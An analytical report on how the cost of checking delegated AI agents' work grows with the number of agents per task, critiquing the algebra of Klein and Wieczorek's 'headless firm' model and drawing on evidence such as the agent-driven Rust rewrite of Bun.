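# How the cost of checking AI agents' work grows with the number of agents on a task

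## What is being counted when delegated work is checked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a job and carries it out with tools that let it search the web, run code, edit files or pass part of the job to another agent. For a large job, developers often set several agents to work at once, each on its own part. A person or another program then has to check whether the combined result is good. Checking takes time and money, and the amount may depend on how many agents took part. Checking the work of twenty agents might take twice as much as checking the work of ten. It might take less if one test covers all of them, or much more if their parts have to fit together.

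In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that companies can hand execution to a market of small specialized agents, and keep that structure, only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of agents on it. Whether it does depends on what is counted as checking. The authors founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents. Most of the notation below is theirs.

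The rest of this report relies mainly on two examples. In the first, a user wants a report on the market for heat pumps in several countries. A separate agent writes each country's chapter from that country's statistics, and no chapter uses a figure from another. An error in the chapter on Poland therefore doesn't affect the chapter on Brazil, and a reader can discard the Poland chapter and use the rest.

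In the second, several agents write an accounting system. Each builds one module, such as invoicing, payroll, purchasing or tax, and all the modules write entries into one shared ledger. Suppose the invoicing module records sales without sales tax, while the tax module treats the recorded amounts as if they included it. Each module passes its own tests, but the company files a wrong tax return. This kind of dependence between parts, which checking each part separately can miss, is called coupling.

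Klein and Wieczorek put research and analytics among the favorable cases for their theory, since people can easily review the output and swap one agent for another. They put core ledgers among the unfavorable ones, since strict rules have to hold across all the entries. Real cases are less clear-cut. Country chapters in a research report should at least use the same currency and base year, and some accounting modules hardly interact.

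### More tasks or more agents

A task is the whole job that a user delegates, such as the heat pump report, and a sub-task is the part that one agent does, such as the report's chapter on Poland. The workflow width, *k*, is the number of agents that work on one task. The ecosystem size, *n*, is the total number of agents available. Throughput, *T*, is the number of tasks completed in a period. The per-task verification cost, *v(k)*, is what it takes to check one whole task of width *k*, measured in a stated unit such as human minutes, test runs or dollars.

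These quantities are easy to confuse. A consulting firm might have 200 agents available, use ten on each report and finish 50 reports a month. If an analyst needs three hours to check each report, checking takes 150 hours a month. At 100 reports a month, it takes 300 hours. The total has doubled, but each report still uses ten agents and takes three hours to check, so the increase doesn't show how checking time changes when more agents work on one report.

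If the firm still produces 50 reports a month but covers twenty countries in each, the monthly total becomes 50 × *v*(20). The firm can't calculate *v*(20) from the old figures. It could be four, six or twelve hours. If another 200 agents come onto the market, the time needed to check a ten-country report need not change, although the wider choice may tempt the firm to use more agents per report. So a company that finds its checking time rises in line with volume has learned something about the effect of *T*, but nothing about the effect of *k*.

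*k* is also ambiguous, because the number of agents can rise when the job gets bigger or when someone splits the same job into smaller parts. If twenty agents write the ten-country report, two to a chapter, the analyst has no more pages to read than before, so the amount of checking per agent halves while the total stays the same. In both running examples, each additional agent brings an additional chapter or module. The amount of work therefore grows with *k*, and comparing checking with *k* also compares it with the work done.

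### Three rates of growth

Checking cost grows sublinearly if the cost per agent, *v(k)/k*, falls towards zero as *k* grows, linearly if that ratio stays about constant, and superlinearly if it rises without limit. The table gives an example of each, in hours.

| Agents on the task (*k*) | √*k*: total | √*k*: per agent | *k*: total | *k*: per agent | *k*²: total | *k*²: per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
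| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 | 1 | 256 | 16 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 64 | 1 | 4,096 | 64 |

With four agents, the three totals are close enough that a manager might not care about the difference. With 64, they are one working day, eight working days and roughly two working years.

Total checking time can grow linearly even when the average time per agent falls. Suppose a check takes ten hours to set up and then one hour per agent. The average is 3.5 hours per agent at *k* = 4, about 1.6 at *k* = 16 and about 1.2 at *k* = 64, but it never drops below one hour, so the growth is linear. Anyone who measured only small teams could easily mistake it for sublinear growth.

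The growth rate also doesn't show how many hours checking takes for a given number of agents. A method that takes 20√*k* hours for *k* agents grows more slowly than one that takes *k*/2 hours, but it takes more hours until *k* reaches 1,600. A firm that never puts more than thirty agents on a job would therefore spend less time checking with the *k*/2 method, despite its higher growth rate.

### Four activities under one name

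"Checking" or "verification" can mean at least four different activities, and their costs depend on different things.

One way to check delegated work is to check its outcome. If agents have built an accounting system, for example, someone can run a month of sample transactions through it and see whether the books balance. An outcome check ignores how the agents got there. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, contrasts it with process-level monitoring, in which the overseer follows intermediate states, resource use and methods while the agent works. Process-level monitoring takes more resources, but the paper describes it as essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result.

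Another activity is evaluating an agent before anyone uses it. A firm might test a payroll agent on a hundred old payroll runs with known answers before giving it access to the ledger. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents carry digital certificates of their skills, and whoever delegates the work verifies these before accepting a bid. The cost of such evaluation grows with the number of agents a firm tries out, and the firm can spread it over everything each agent later does. Twenty hours of testing for an agent that goes on to do 400 jobs comes to three minutes a job. A firm can also easily book those hours under procurement, which makes checking look cheaper than it is.

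An unbalanced ledger is enough to detect a failure, but attributing the failure requires someone to find the agent and the step that went wrong. With 64 modules, there are more places to look than with four. The firm pays for this search only when something fails, so the average cost per task depends on how often failures occur as well as how hard the search is.

Finally, someone has to sign for the result, accepting responsibility for it. In many institutions this person is still human even when an AI system does the work, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) bases its economic model of checking on that arrangement. Responsibility gets more complicated when agents subcontract. If A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C, Tomašev and colleagues would have B verify C's work and answer to A for all of it. A then checks B's own work and uses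 signed records from B to check that B properly verified C's. Signing once per task takes a few seconds at any width, but the reading that a conscientious person does before signing may well grow with *k*.

### Who pays

A person, another model, or a machine that runs tests can do the checking, and the time and money required differ a great deal. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team also trained a model to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. It agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

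The more recent *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. It used a small commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge AI output on 220 of these tasks. The model's verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent, though with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent. Both this result and the earlier one measure agreement on whether one document is at least as good as another. Confirming that a document contains no errors is a much stricter standard, and 70 percent agreement would be far too low for checking a ledger.

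Machines can do part of the checking, so the total time spent on checking can grow while the human time stays the same. For example, a checking model might spend ten minutes on each chapter of the heat pump report, while an analyst spends half an hour on the summary and the three claims the model rates most doubtful. If the report grows from ten chapters to forty, machine time rises from 100 minutes to 400, but the analyst still spends half an hour.

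The analyst's checking time stays flat because the analyst reads only three doubtful claims in all, so more go out unread as the report gets longer. Reading three per chapter would make that time quadruple along with the number of chapters. Flat human checking time may therefore mean that the machines check well, or that people are checking a smaller share of the doubtful claims.

How fast the cost of checking grows can also depend on whether it is counted in expert minutes or dollars. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating work falls while slow feedback and the scarcity of experts push up the cost of human verification. If so, the dollar cost of a check can rise every year even if it takes the same number of expert minutes.

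### When checking is easier than doing

People delegate partly because they expect checking work to be easier than doing it, and often it is. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Mathematical proofs can be extremely hard to find, yet Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, can go through a finished one step by step without a mathematician. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) also uses this example.

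However, checking can take as much work as doing the task, or more. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

A strategy memo is close to that last case. Suppose an agent writes that a rival has lost two large contracts, that demand will grow six percent a year, and that the company should therefore leave Spain. If the memo gives no sources, the reviewer has to redo the research on the contracts and the forecast. Even then, the reviewer can't confirm the advice about Spain by checking sources.

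Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that checking is difficult because a reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it, whereas the author gains that understanding while doing the work. They think reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, but theirs is a perspective article and they did not measure this. Checking looks less demanding in the GDPval figures, where tasks took experts seven hours on average and a comparison took a little over one. But those graders had to say which piece of work was better, which can be done without tracing every number to its origin.

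Preparation can make work easier to check. With good test cases, a reviewer can check a solution without reading the code line by line, and with an answer key, a grader can mark a competition problem at a glance. An agent that attached a source and page number to every claim in the memo would spare the reviewer most of the search. Tests also help with the accounting system, but they show only that the books balance for the transactions someone thought to try, and the owner wants them to balance for every possible transaction.

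The cost of a check also depends on how thorough it is. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses a level of effort *s* between 0 and 1. One of their formulas for the chance of catching an error is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where α is the worker's skill at checking, and one of their example cost functions is *s* + *s*²/2. With α = 2, half effort catches 63 percent of errors at a cost of 0.625, and full effort catches 86 percent at a cost of 1.5. The worker finds the obvious mistakes first, and then has to recompute results or call in an outside expert to find more. A figure for *v(k)* therefore means little unless we know how thorough the checks were. If reviewers skim a 64-chapter report and read a four-chapter one closely, the cost per agent falls because the longer report was checked less thoroughly.

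Easy checks don't guarantee that the total work of checking grows slowly, either. A book of *k* sudokus takes *k* times as long to check as a single one, however quick each grid is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that if nobody can verify a sub-task precisely with reasonable effort, the system should keep splitting it until each piece fits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. This makes each local check (the test of one agent's output on its own) easier, but it also increases the number of pieces. That could be worthwhile for the market report. In the accounting system, however, every split creates another module that writes to the ledger, and the sales tax mistake would still pass all the local checks.

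## What does the model behind the question say, and does its algebra hold?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people if they could buy every service on the market. He answered that buying has its own costs, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check what arrives. According to the business school IMD, this means a firm grows until handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as carrying it out on the market. Firms should therefore get smaller when outside work becomes cheaper to coordinate, and Klein and Wieczorek think AI agents make it cheaper.

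In *The Mediocrity Tax*, a newsletter post based on their paper, Klein explains the idea through business software. Large companies knowingly bought suites with mediocre modules because getting fifteen specialized tools from fifteen vendors to work together would have cost more. Language models lower that cost by translating between systems that nobody designed to work together, so a company can hire a specialist for each job.

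The paper calls a company organized this way a headless firm and compares it to an hourglass. A user states a goal at the top, and many specialized agents compete to do the work at the bottom. The narrow middle is a layer of shared protocols that routes the work, enforces permissions and keeps records.

### Where the pairwise costs go

Klein and Wieczorek divide the cost of coordination into integration, verification and governance. Integration means connecting agents so they can exchange data. Governance covers permissions, audit trails and the rules about who may change what.

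The case for the hourglass is simplest for integration. If every tool needs its own link to every other, *n* tools need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Fifteen tools need 105 and thirty need 435, so doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the links, which is growth of order *n*², or O(*n*²). These figures are worst cases, since few companies link every system to every other. If each tool instead connects once to a shared protocol, *n* tools need *n* connections, which is growth of order *n*. Adding a sixteenth tool then takes one new connection instead of up to fifteen. Klein and Wieczorek's main example of such a protocol is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to tools and data.

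The paper calls coordination costs topology-dominated when they depend mainly on the number of connections between agents, and throughput-dominated when they depend mainly on the number of tasks the firm completes.

A shared protocol can make modules easier to integrate without making their work easier to verify. It can ensure that the invoicing module sends the tax module a correctly labeled amount, but one module may still treat that amount as including sales tax while the other treats it as excluding it. Klein and Wieczorek accept that such dependence can bring back the pairwise costs, which is why they call the hourglass stable if and only if *v(k)* grows sublinearly. If it doesn't, they expect companies to bring the work back in-house.

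This condition matters only if the number of agents per task grows. If a firm always puts ten agents on a report, its checking costs rise in proportion to the number of reports even if *v(k)* is quadratic, so it counts as throughput-dominated. But the theory predicts a market of ever narrower specialists, which is a reason to expect more agents per task. A job that took five broad agents might then take twenty narrow ones.

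Coase's rule also compares the cost of buying work from outside with the cost of doing it in-house, and the condition on *v(k)* covers only the first. Employees who write invoicing and tax modules inside one company also have to agree on the meaning of "amount", and someone has to check that they did. If the cost of checking in-house work grows just as fast with the number of parts, a superlinear *v(k)* is no reason for the company to stop buying from outside. In-house teams may well have an advantage, since they can settle a definition in one meeting, but one would have to estimate that advantage to show that a firm should take the work back.

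### The formula for checking

For a single task of width *k*, the authors' verification cost is

*v(k) = b·k^γ + d·q·k²*

The term *b·k^γ* is the cost of local checks on a task with *k* agents. With one agent the cost is *b*, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it rises as agents join. With γ = 1, every agent adds the same amount. With γ = 0.5, four times as many agents need only twice as much checking. With γ = 0, the cost stays at *b* because one set of tests covers any number of agents. The exponent is assumed to be below 1 because agents can share tests.

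The term *d·q·k²* is the cost of checking whether the agents' outputs are consistent. Four agents form 6 pairs, 16 form 120 and 64 form 2,016, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, *k*. The constant *d* sets the cost of reconciling a pair and absorbs the factor of one half from the pair count. The coupling intensity *q* runs from 0, where no outputs depend on each other, to 1. Klein and Wieczorek call the square a worst case and say that checking in layers or by sampling can lower the exponent, though the cost would still depend somewhat on the connections.

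Suppose *b* = *d* = 1, γ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01. These values are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Agents (*k*) | Local checks (√*k*) | Coupling (0.01*k*²) | Total | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.16 | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.56 | 6.56 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 8 | 40.96 | 48.96 | 0.77 |

Coupling accounts for 7 percent of the cost with four agents and 84 percent with 64. The two terms are equal when √*k* = 0.01*k*², so *k*^1.5 = 100 and *k* is about 21.5. In general, they are equal when *k* = (*b*/(*dq*))^(1/(2−γ)). Cutting *q* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this value of *k* to 100 agents.

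The cost per agent starts to rise before that point, at about 14 agents. The total cost triples from 4 to 16 agents and then grows by a factor of about 7.5 from 16 to 64, although the number of agents quadruples each time. A company that had tried only 4 and 16 agents might reasonably expect the cost to keep growing more slowly than the number of agents.

### A rising marginal cost gives the wrong total

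Lemma 1 is the paper's justification for the exponent γ. It applies to a firm that evaluates tasks with a library of reusable tests from a fixed domain, such as a script that compares the figures in a country chapter with the cited statistics. According to the lemma, if the marginal cost of extending this library grows sublinearly with *k*, then the local cost of checking a task is at most of order *k^γ*, with γ below 1.

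As written, this is false. The marginal cost is the cost of adding one more agent's tests, and the total cost is the sum of the marginal costs. If the marginal cost of the *k*th agent is √*k*, it grows sublinearly, as the lemma requires. But the total for *k* agents is √1 + √2 + … + √*k*, or about two thirds of *k*^1.5, which is superlinear. For 64 agents the total is about 345, whereas *k*^0.5 would give 8. Even a constant marginal cost of 1 gives a total of *k*, which is linear.

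For the total to grow sublinearly, the marginal cost has to fall towards zero. If it falls but levels off above zero, the total ends up growing linearly. When the total is √*k*, the marginal cost is about 1/(2√*k*), so the sixteenth agent should add about 0.125 and the sixty-fourth about 0.063. More generally, when the total is of order *k^γ*, the marginal cost falls like *k*^(γ−1).

Klein and Wieczorek probably meant that the total cost of the library grows sublinearly. That fits their explanation of the lemma, which associates γ near 1 with proportionally more work for each additional provider. But if their local cost is the total cost of extending the library, the lemma merely restates its assumption. They concede something close to this in their limitations, where they write that γ is "asserted to be less than one" rather than derived from first principles.

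The lemma also covers only the cost of building tests, and a firm has to run them too. One script may serve 64 country chapters, but it has to run 64 times, and an analyst has to look at whatever it flags. Spreading the cost of the script over a thousand reports makes each report cheaper to check, but the number of runs still grows with *k* in the same way. So the cost of local checking grows sublinearly only if the cost of running the tests and reading the results does too, or stays too small to matter at the widths a firm uses. How much of this work agents' tests can share in practice has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the lemma.

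### Two meanings of *q*

The coupling term has its own problem, because the paper defines *q* in two ways that lead to different formulas. It first describes *q* as, for example, the probability that a task triggers reconciliation between providers. The formula works on that definition. If reconciliation means comparing every pair, it costs about *k*² when it happens, so the average over many tasks is *qk*².

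A manager who budgets from the average may still be surprised, because no single task takes close to that amount. With 64 agents and *q* = 0.01, 99 tasks in a hundred take 8 units to check and the remaining one takes 4,104, which gives the average of 48.96 in the table.

Later in the same passage, Klein and Wieczorek define *q* as *m*/*k*, where *m* of the *k* agents on the task are coupled. They say that each pair among those *m* agents needs reconciling, so the work grows with *m*². Since *m* = *qk*, *m*² equals *q*²*k*², but they write *qk*². If 16 of 64 agents are coupled, *q* is 0.25 and *m*² is 256, while their formula gives 1,024.

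For small *q*, the difference changes the practical conclusion. With *q* = 0.01, the two parts of the cost are equal at about 464 agents if the coupling term is *q*²*k*², instead of 21.5 if it is *qk*². A task with 64 agents would therefore have a serious coupling problem under *qk*² and almost none under *q*²*k*². The formula *qk*² also works if *q* is the share of all pairs that need reconciling, which is probably the most useful reading because those pairs can be counted.

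Proposition 1 uses *q* in yet another way. It states that if *q* grows in proportion to the ecosystem size *n*, verification cost becomes quadratic and the hourglass loses its advantage. But *q* is defined as a number between 0 and 1, so it can't keep growing with *n*. If *q* were 0.01 in a market of 100 agents and grew in proportion to *n*, it would reach its maximum of 1 at 10,000 agents.

The intended quantity might be the number of other agents on which each agent depends, which can exceed 1. If so, the number of coupled pairs on a task would be *k* times that number, divided by two, and the formula should contain *k* instead of *k*².

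The proposition also puts the danger in the wrong place. With *k* fixed, a rising *q* makes a task's coupling cost grow linearly with *n* until *q* reaches its ceiling. With *q* fixed, the cost is already quadratic in *k*. By the paper's own criterion, any constant coupling intensity above zero is therefore enough to get the hourglass into trouble once tasks become wide.

### What sublinear growth requires

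It helps to replace *q* with something countable. Let *L(k)* be the total cost of local checks, *P(k)* the expected number of pairs that need reconciling and *c* the cost of reconciling one pair. Then

*v(k)/k = L(k)/k + c·P(k)/k*

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the cost per agent falls towards zero only if both terms do. Local checking and the number of coupled pairs must therefore both grow more slowly than the number of agents. In the original notation, *q* has to shrink faster than 1/*k* as tasks get wider.

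This is a strong requirement, because sublinear growth is possible only if the average number of coupled partners per agent falls towards zero. Suppose each country chapter in the heat pump report takes its exchange rate from the chapter before it. Each chapter is then coupled to at most two others, however long the report is, but the number of links to check still grows linearly, from 63 in a report with 64 chapters to 127 in one with 128. Eight coupled pairs among 64 chapters and sixteen among 256 would fit sublinear growth. At most a quarter of the chapters in the shorter report would then be coupled to another, and at most an eighth in the longer one.

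There's little reason to expect *q* to fall by itself, particularly if it is the probability that a task needs reconciliation. Suppose each pair of agents has a 0.1 percent chance of conflicting, independently of the other pairs. The chance of at least one conflict is then 0.6 percent with four agents, 11 percent with 16, and 87 percent with 64. Real conflicts are unlikely to be independent, and good design could make them rarer in large projects, but that design takes work that a model with a constant *q* leaves out.

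If every module depends only on the ledger's written specification, a reviewer may be able to check each module against that document and skip the pairwise comparisons. That would change the formula itself, which assumes that coupled agents must be checked pair by pair.

Klein and Wieczorek also state their condition more loosely, requiring only that *q* stay low, and they expect the user interface to keep *k* manageable. With *q* = 0.0001 and the other values unchanged, the coupling cost at thirty agents would be 0.09, compared with 5.5 for local checks. So the hourglass could be practical below some width.

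That is a claim about the size of the cost over a limited range, and it can hold even if *v(k)* is superlinear. It's also more modest than the paper's description of the hourglass as "economically inevitable" and its suggestion that one orchestrator could manage millions of agents. An orchestrator could do that by running a million small tasks. With the values in the table, putting a million agents on one task would cost 1,000 units for local checks and ten billion for coupling.

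### Where the authors expect it to work

Klein and Wieczorek limit their prediction to work that mostly reads data or makes reversible changes. They expect the hourglass to fail in safety-critical control, core ledgers and other systems whose components depend tightly on a shared state. Their middle case, between research reports and ledgers, is a company that keeps one authoritative database, such as its customer records. Agents that research leads, draft emails or sort support requests mainly read the database, and any changes they propose go through a person or an automatic policy before taking effect. The company can then replace one drafting agent with another without changing the records.

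This arrangement probably does reduce coupling, because agents that can't write directly to the database can't overwrite each other's entries. But read-only access and reversible actions don't guarantee that few outputs depend on each other. Two agents that only read can still use different base years, and their chapters will contradict each other. Reversibility mainly reduces the harm from missed errors. If the company can withdraw a bad email draft in a second, it may sensibly check fewer drafts, but it then spends less on checking because it accepts more errors. The cost of checking drafts to a fixed standard could still grow with *k* as before.

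Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, draw a similar boundary without the equation. They argue that a software firm can offer a capability as a separate component when others can easily verify the output and take over responsibility for it. Extracting data from invoices usually meets both conditions, but an audit opinion doesn't. *v(k)* doesn't capture the responsibility condition, because a result can be easy to check and still need a particular person to answer for it.

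### Predictions that leave *k* out

The paper makes two predictions that companies could test with their own records. One is that the work of adding another agent provider stays about constant as the ecosystem grows if there is a shared protocol, but rises in proportion to *n* if there isn't. The paper suggests estimating this work from code histories and the time taken to close engineering tickets, in organizations that run both older integrations and newer agent systems. This would be a reasonable test of the argument about integration.

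The paper's other prediction is that *C/T*, the total coordination cost divided by the number of tasks completed, stays stable or grows slowly as *n* rises. If coupling intensity increases with *n*, *C/T* should rise sharply. The paper proposes tracking the ratio over time and suggests that the cleanest test would compare companies that adopt shared protocols with companies that extend their custom integrations.

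Tracking *C/T* as *n* rises doesn't test whether checking grows sublinearly in *k*. If the consulting firm keeps using ten agents on each report, its checking time per report stays the same as the market grows, whether *v(k)* grows like √*k*, *k* or *k*². The hourglass theory predicts a stable ratio, but so does a theory with quadratic checking if the width of tasks and their coupling don't change.

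The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. If the firm starts using twenty agents to cover twenty countries per report, *C/T* rises even if checking grows sublinearly, because the reports are bigger. Klein and Wieczorek list possible changes in width over time among the confounds, but one would want to study those changes to learn how *v(k)* grows.

*C/T* also combines integration, verification and governance in one figure. Suppose integration falls from ten hours per task to four while checking rises from three hours to nine. The sum stays at thirteen, so the ratio alone doesn't show that checking has tripled.

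A direct test would record the width of each task and the hours spent checking it to a fixed standard. The firm could commission the same ten-country report from five, ten and twenty agents to see how finer splitting changes the checking time. It could then vary the number of countries, with one agent per country, to see the effect of bigger jobs. The test would have to include some wide tasks, because in the worked example the cost per agent is still falling at thirteen agents.

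### The evidence so far

Klein and Wieczorek chose the model's functional forms for tractability. They don't claim to have tested the model, and they leave full validation to future work. As early signals, they report that connecting a new tool through the Model Context Protocol often takes close to constant effort, and that developers can swap a search provider or drafting model without changing what the user sees, though they call the evidence from swapping anecdotal confirmation. Both observations concern how easily agents can be connected and replaced, so neither bears on *v(k)*. A company could replace its drafting agent in five minutes and still need a week to check whether the new drafts agree with everything else.

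Most companies also couldn't yet supply the data the cost model needs, according to the paper that proposes it. To measure *k* or reuse a test, someone has to know how the work is actually done, including the exceptions and how often each one occurs. Much of this exists only in employees' habits and in the software screens they click through. Klein, in *AI Agents Never Graduate from Onboarding*, gives the example of a purchasing system that sends requests submitted after the 25th of the month to a different approval queue. A new employee learns this on the second day, but an agent can't know it unless someone writes it down, and a reusable test written without that knowledge would miss it too. The cost-model paper concedes that its model will remain theoretical until software records these processes.

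The authors have a commercial interest in that layer through their company, Mantix. Their newsletter posts argue that independent infrastructure should supply the missing process knowledge, and *The Layer Nobody Is Building* continues that argument. Their commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence for their claims about what companies lack, but it doesn't affect whether √1 + √2 + √3 + … grows superlinearly, which readers can check for themselves. *The Mediocrity Tax* also acknowledges that nobody can fully build a headless firm today.

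There seems to be no published reply to the model's algebra, but later research has measured related costs. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, defines a "contextual transaction cost" for groups of agents as a weighted sum of computing and delay, handoffs, information lost in summaries, drift in meaning, verification and governance. Liu ran small commercial models on software repair, long documents, legal review and literature synthesis, twelve times for each way of organizing the agents. A single agent scored 92.0 for quality, with a cost index of 0.93. Agents that shared a common memory scored 94.1, about two points higher, but their cost index was 9.79, about ten times as high.

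With twelve runs each, the difference in quality could easily be noise, but the difference in cost is less likely to be. Liu's index is consistent with the general worry that dividing work creates costs between the agents. We can't use it to estimate γ or *q*, because it mixes verification with five other costs and Liu didn't vary the number of agents step by step in the real runs. In simulations that did vary it, the most efficient number was one when the agents debated in free text, and it reached five to ten when they communicated in a more structured way and made less similar errors. Those figures depend on the simulations' assumptions.

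*TraceFix* (2026) comes closer to isolating the coupling term, although it checks the agents' coordination rules, not their work. It uses TLC, a program that explores the states a set of rules can lead to and looks for violations. The median check took less than a second, but three took between 45 and 57 seconds, and all three involved seven agents with many locks or communication channels between them. These results fit a cost that depends on both the number of agents and the density of their connections, as *d·q·k²* does, but teams of seven are too small to show whether the exponent is 2.

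## When can one test serve many parts of the work?

Klein and Wieczorek expect local checks to take less work per agent because agents can share tests, which is possible for some work. Suppose the firm that sells the heat pump report spends 40 hours writing a script that compares every figure in a chapter with the official table the chapter cites. The same script works for Belgium and Poland, so nobody has to rewrite it when the report covers another country. Computer scientists use the term "oracle" for a trusted procedure for telling right results from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or an older program whose output people trust.

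### A fixed cost and a running cost

If an oracle costs *F* to build and *r* to run on one part, checking *k* parts costs

*F* + *r·k*

which is *F/k* + *r* per part. With *F* at 40 hours and *r* at three minutes, the firm's costs would be:

| Chapters (*k*) | Total hours | Minutes per chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5 | 243 |
| 64 | 43.2 | 40.5 |
| 800 | 80 | 6 |
| 8,000 | 440 | 3.3 |

Checking always takes at least three minutes per chapter, so the total time still grows linearly. But writing the script takes longer than all its runs together until *k* reaches *F/r*, which is 800 here, and no heat pump report has that many chapters. Going from 10 chapters to 64 adds only 7 percent to the total, so the firm could reasonably budget a fixed amount of time for checking. It would also get a misleadingly low estimate of the exponent γ, about 0.03 between 10 and 64 chapters, whereas the same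 formula gives about 0.74 between 800 and 8,000 chapters.

Those three minutes are machine time. A person has to look when the script flags something, and some flags will be false alarms. If the script flags two figures per chapter and an analyst needs six minutes for each, the analyst spends 12 minutes on every chapter, four times as long as the machine. For 64 chapters that is nearly 13 hours, and the total doubles when the number of chapters doubles. The analyst's hours can stay flat as chapters are added only if flags are rare or if other agents investigate and repair what the script flags.

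The cost per part can fall below *r* if one run covers many parts. In the accounting system, someone can put a month of sample transactions through all the modules at once. If that run costs the same with 64 modules as with four, the cost per module falls towards zero as modules are added, and checking is sublinear. Usually the larger run costs a little more, because a new payroll module, for example, needs payroll transactions that weren't in the test for invoicing. The costs of building and running the test then both rise with *k*. Reuse works best when the parts are alike, as the country chapters are, or when someone has already written down how the whole should behave.

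### A million assertions that already existed

Bun is a program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript applications. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, as Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that did the translation.

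The work ran in about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop in which agents took a job from a list, did it and had it reviewed. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Bun's existing test suite made this feasible. On one version of Linux, it contains 60,624 tests and makes 1,386,826 assertions about what Bun should do. The tests are written in TypeScript and exercise Bun from the outside, so the same tests apply to both the Zig and Rust versions. In the formula, *F* was close to zero for the port because Bun's developers had already written the tests over several years.

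The Rust compiler was another shared oracle. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a work queue. Once the code compiled, they moved on to the tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the full suite passed on Linux a day and a half later. By May 14 it passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

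That took 135 automated builds that ran tests, by Sumner's count, with the suite split across as many as 60 machines' worth of jobs on Linux alone. So even when one run covers all the parts, the total cost is the cost of a run times the number of rounds of repair. More parts probably mean more faults and therefore more rounds, although each round can expose hundreds of faults at once.

The agents' own reviewing grew with the amount of work. While they were fixing compiler errors, the 64 agents formed 16 groups of four, in which one agent wrote a fix, two looked for reasons it was wrong and one applied their corrections. Half the agents were therefore reviewers, and doubling the number of groups would have doubled the number of reviewers. The whole port, including both writing and checking, would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

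Human checking grew much less. Nobody read all million lines of new code, which at 500 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Sumner read the translation guide that the agents followed, watched their output for most of the 11 days, and read a lot of the Rust code alongside the original Zig. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and that the tests were running and not being skipped. When he found a recurring mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and left the repairs to the agents.

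This is good evidence that one person can supervise a very wide task when a strong oracle exists. It doesn't measure how human time grows with *k*, because there was only one port, and its one supervisor didn't record hours of checking per file.

### What the tests let through

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The developers had fixed all of them. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

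One of them involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. In the Zig code, this line also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. Zig ran that step in every version of the program. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users install, so that version no longer added the file, and page refreshes failed in some projects. The version developers use for debugging still worked.

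A placeholder that an agent left in the code caused another regression by cutting the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, but a test suite is unlikely to contain a project that large.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on the suite at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the suite was good enough to catch the faults in a million lines of new code. He has a point, since by July the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release and that the suite had evidently missed.

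A port needs less from a test suite than a new program does, since the agents had the old code to copy and weren't deciding what Bun should do. Rust's compiler also guards against a class of memory errors that tests often miss. But that protection is weaker inside code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks the compiler would normally do. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself generated by AI, counted 13,365 unsafe sites in May, and about 4 percent of the new code was in unsafe blocks in July.

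Other methods found faults that the suite hadn't exposed. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis put together partly by AI agents, describes a search through the compiled machine code that confirmed 23 places where the Rust compiler had produced wrong instructions because the ported code broke its rules about memory. In the week of the merge, Bun's developers also patched 36 security flaws that an attacker could reach, according to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of these flaws may have come from the Zig version. The developers rejected three of the automatic repairs, michaellady reports, because two introduced new memory errors and the other didn't fix the flaw.

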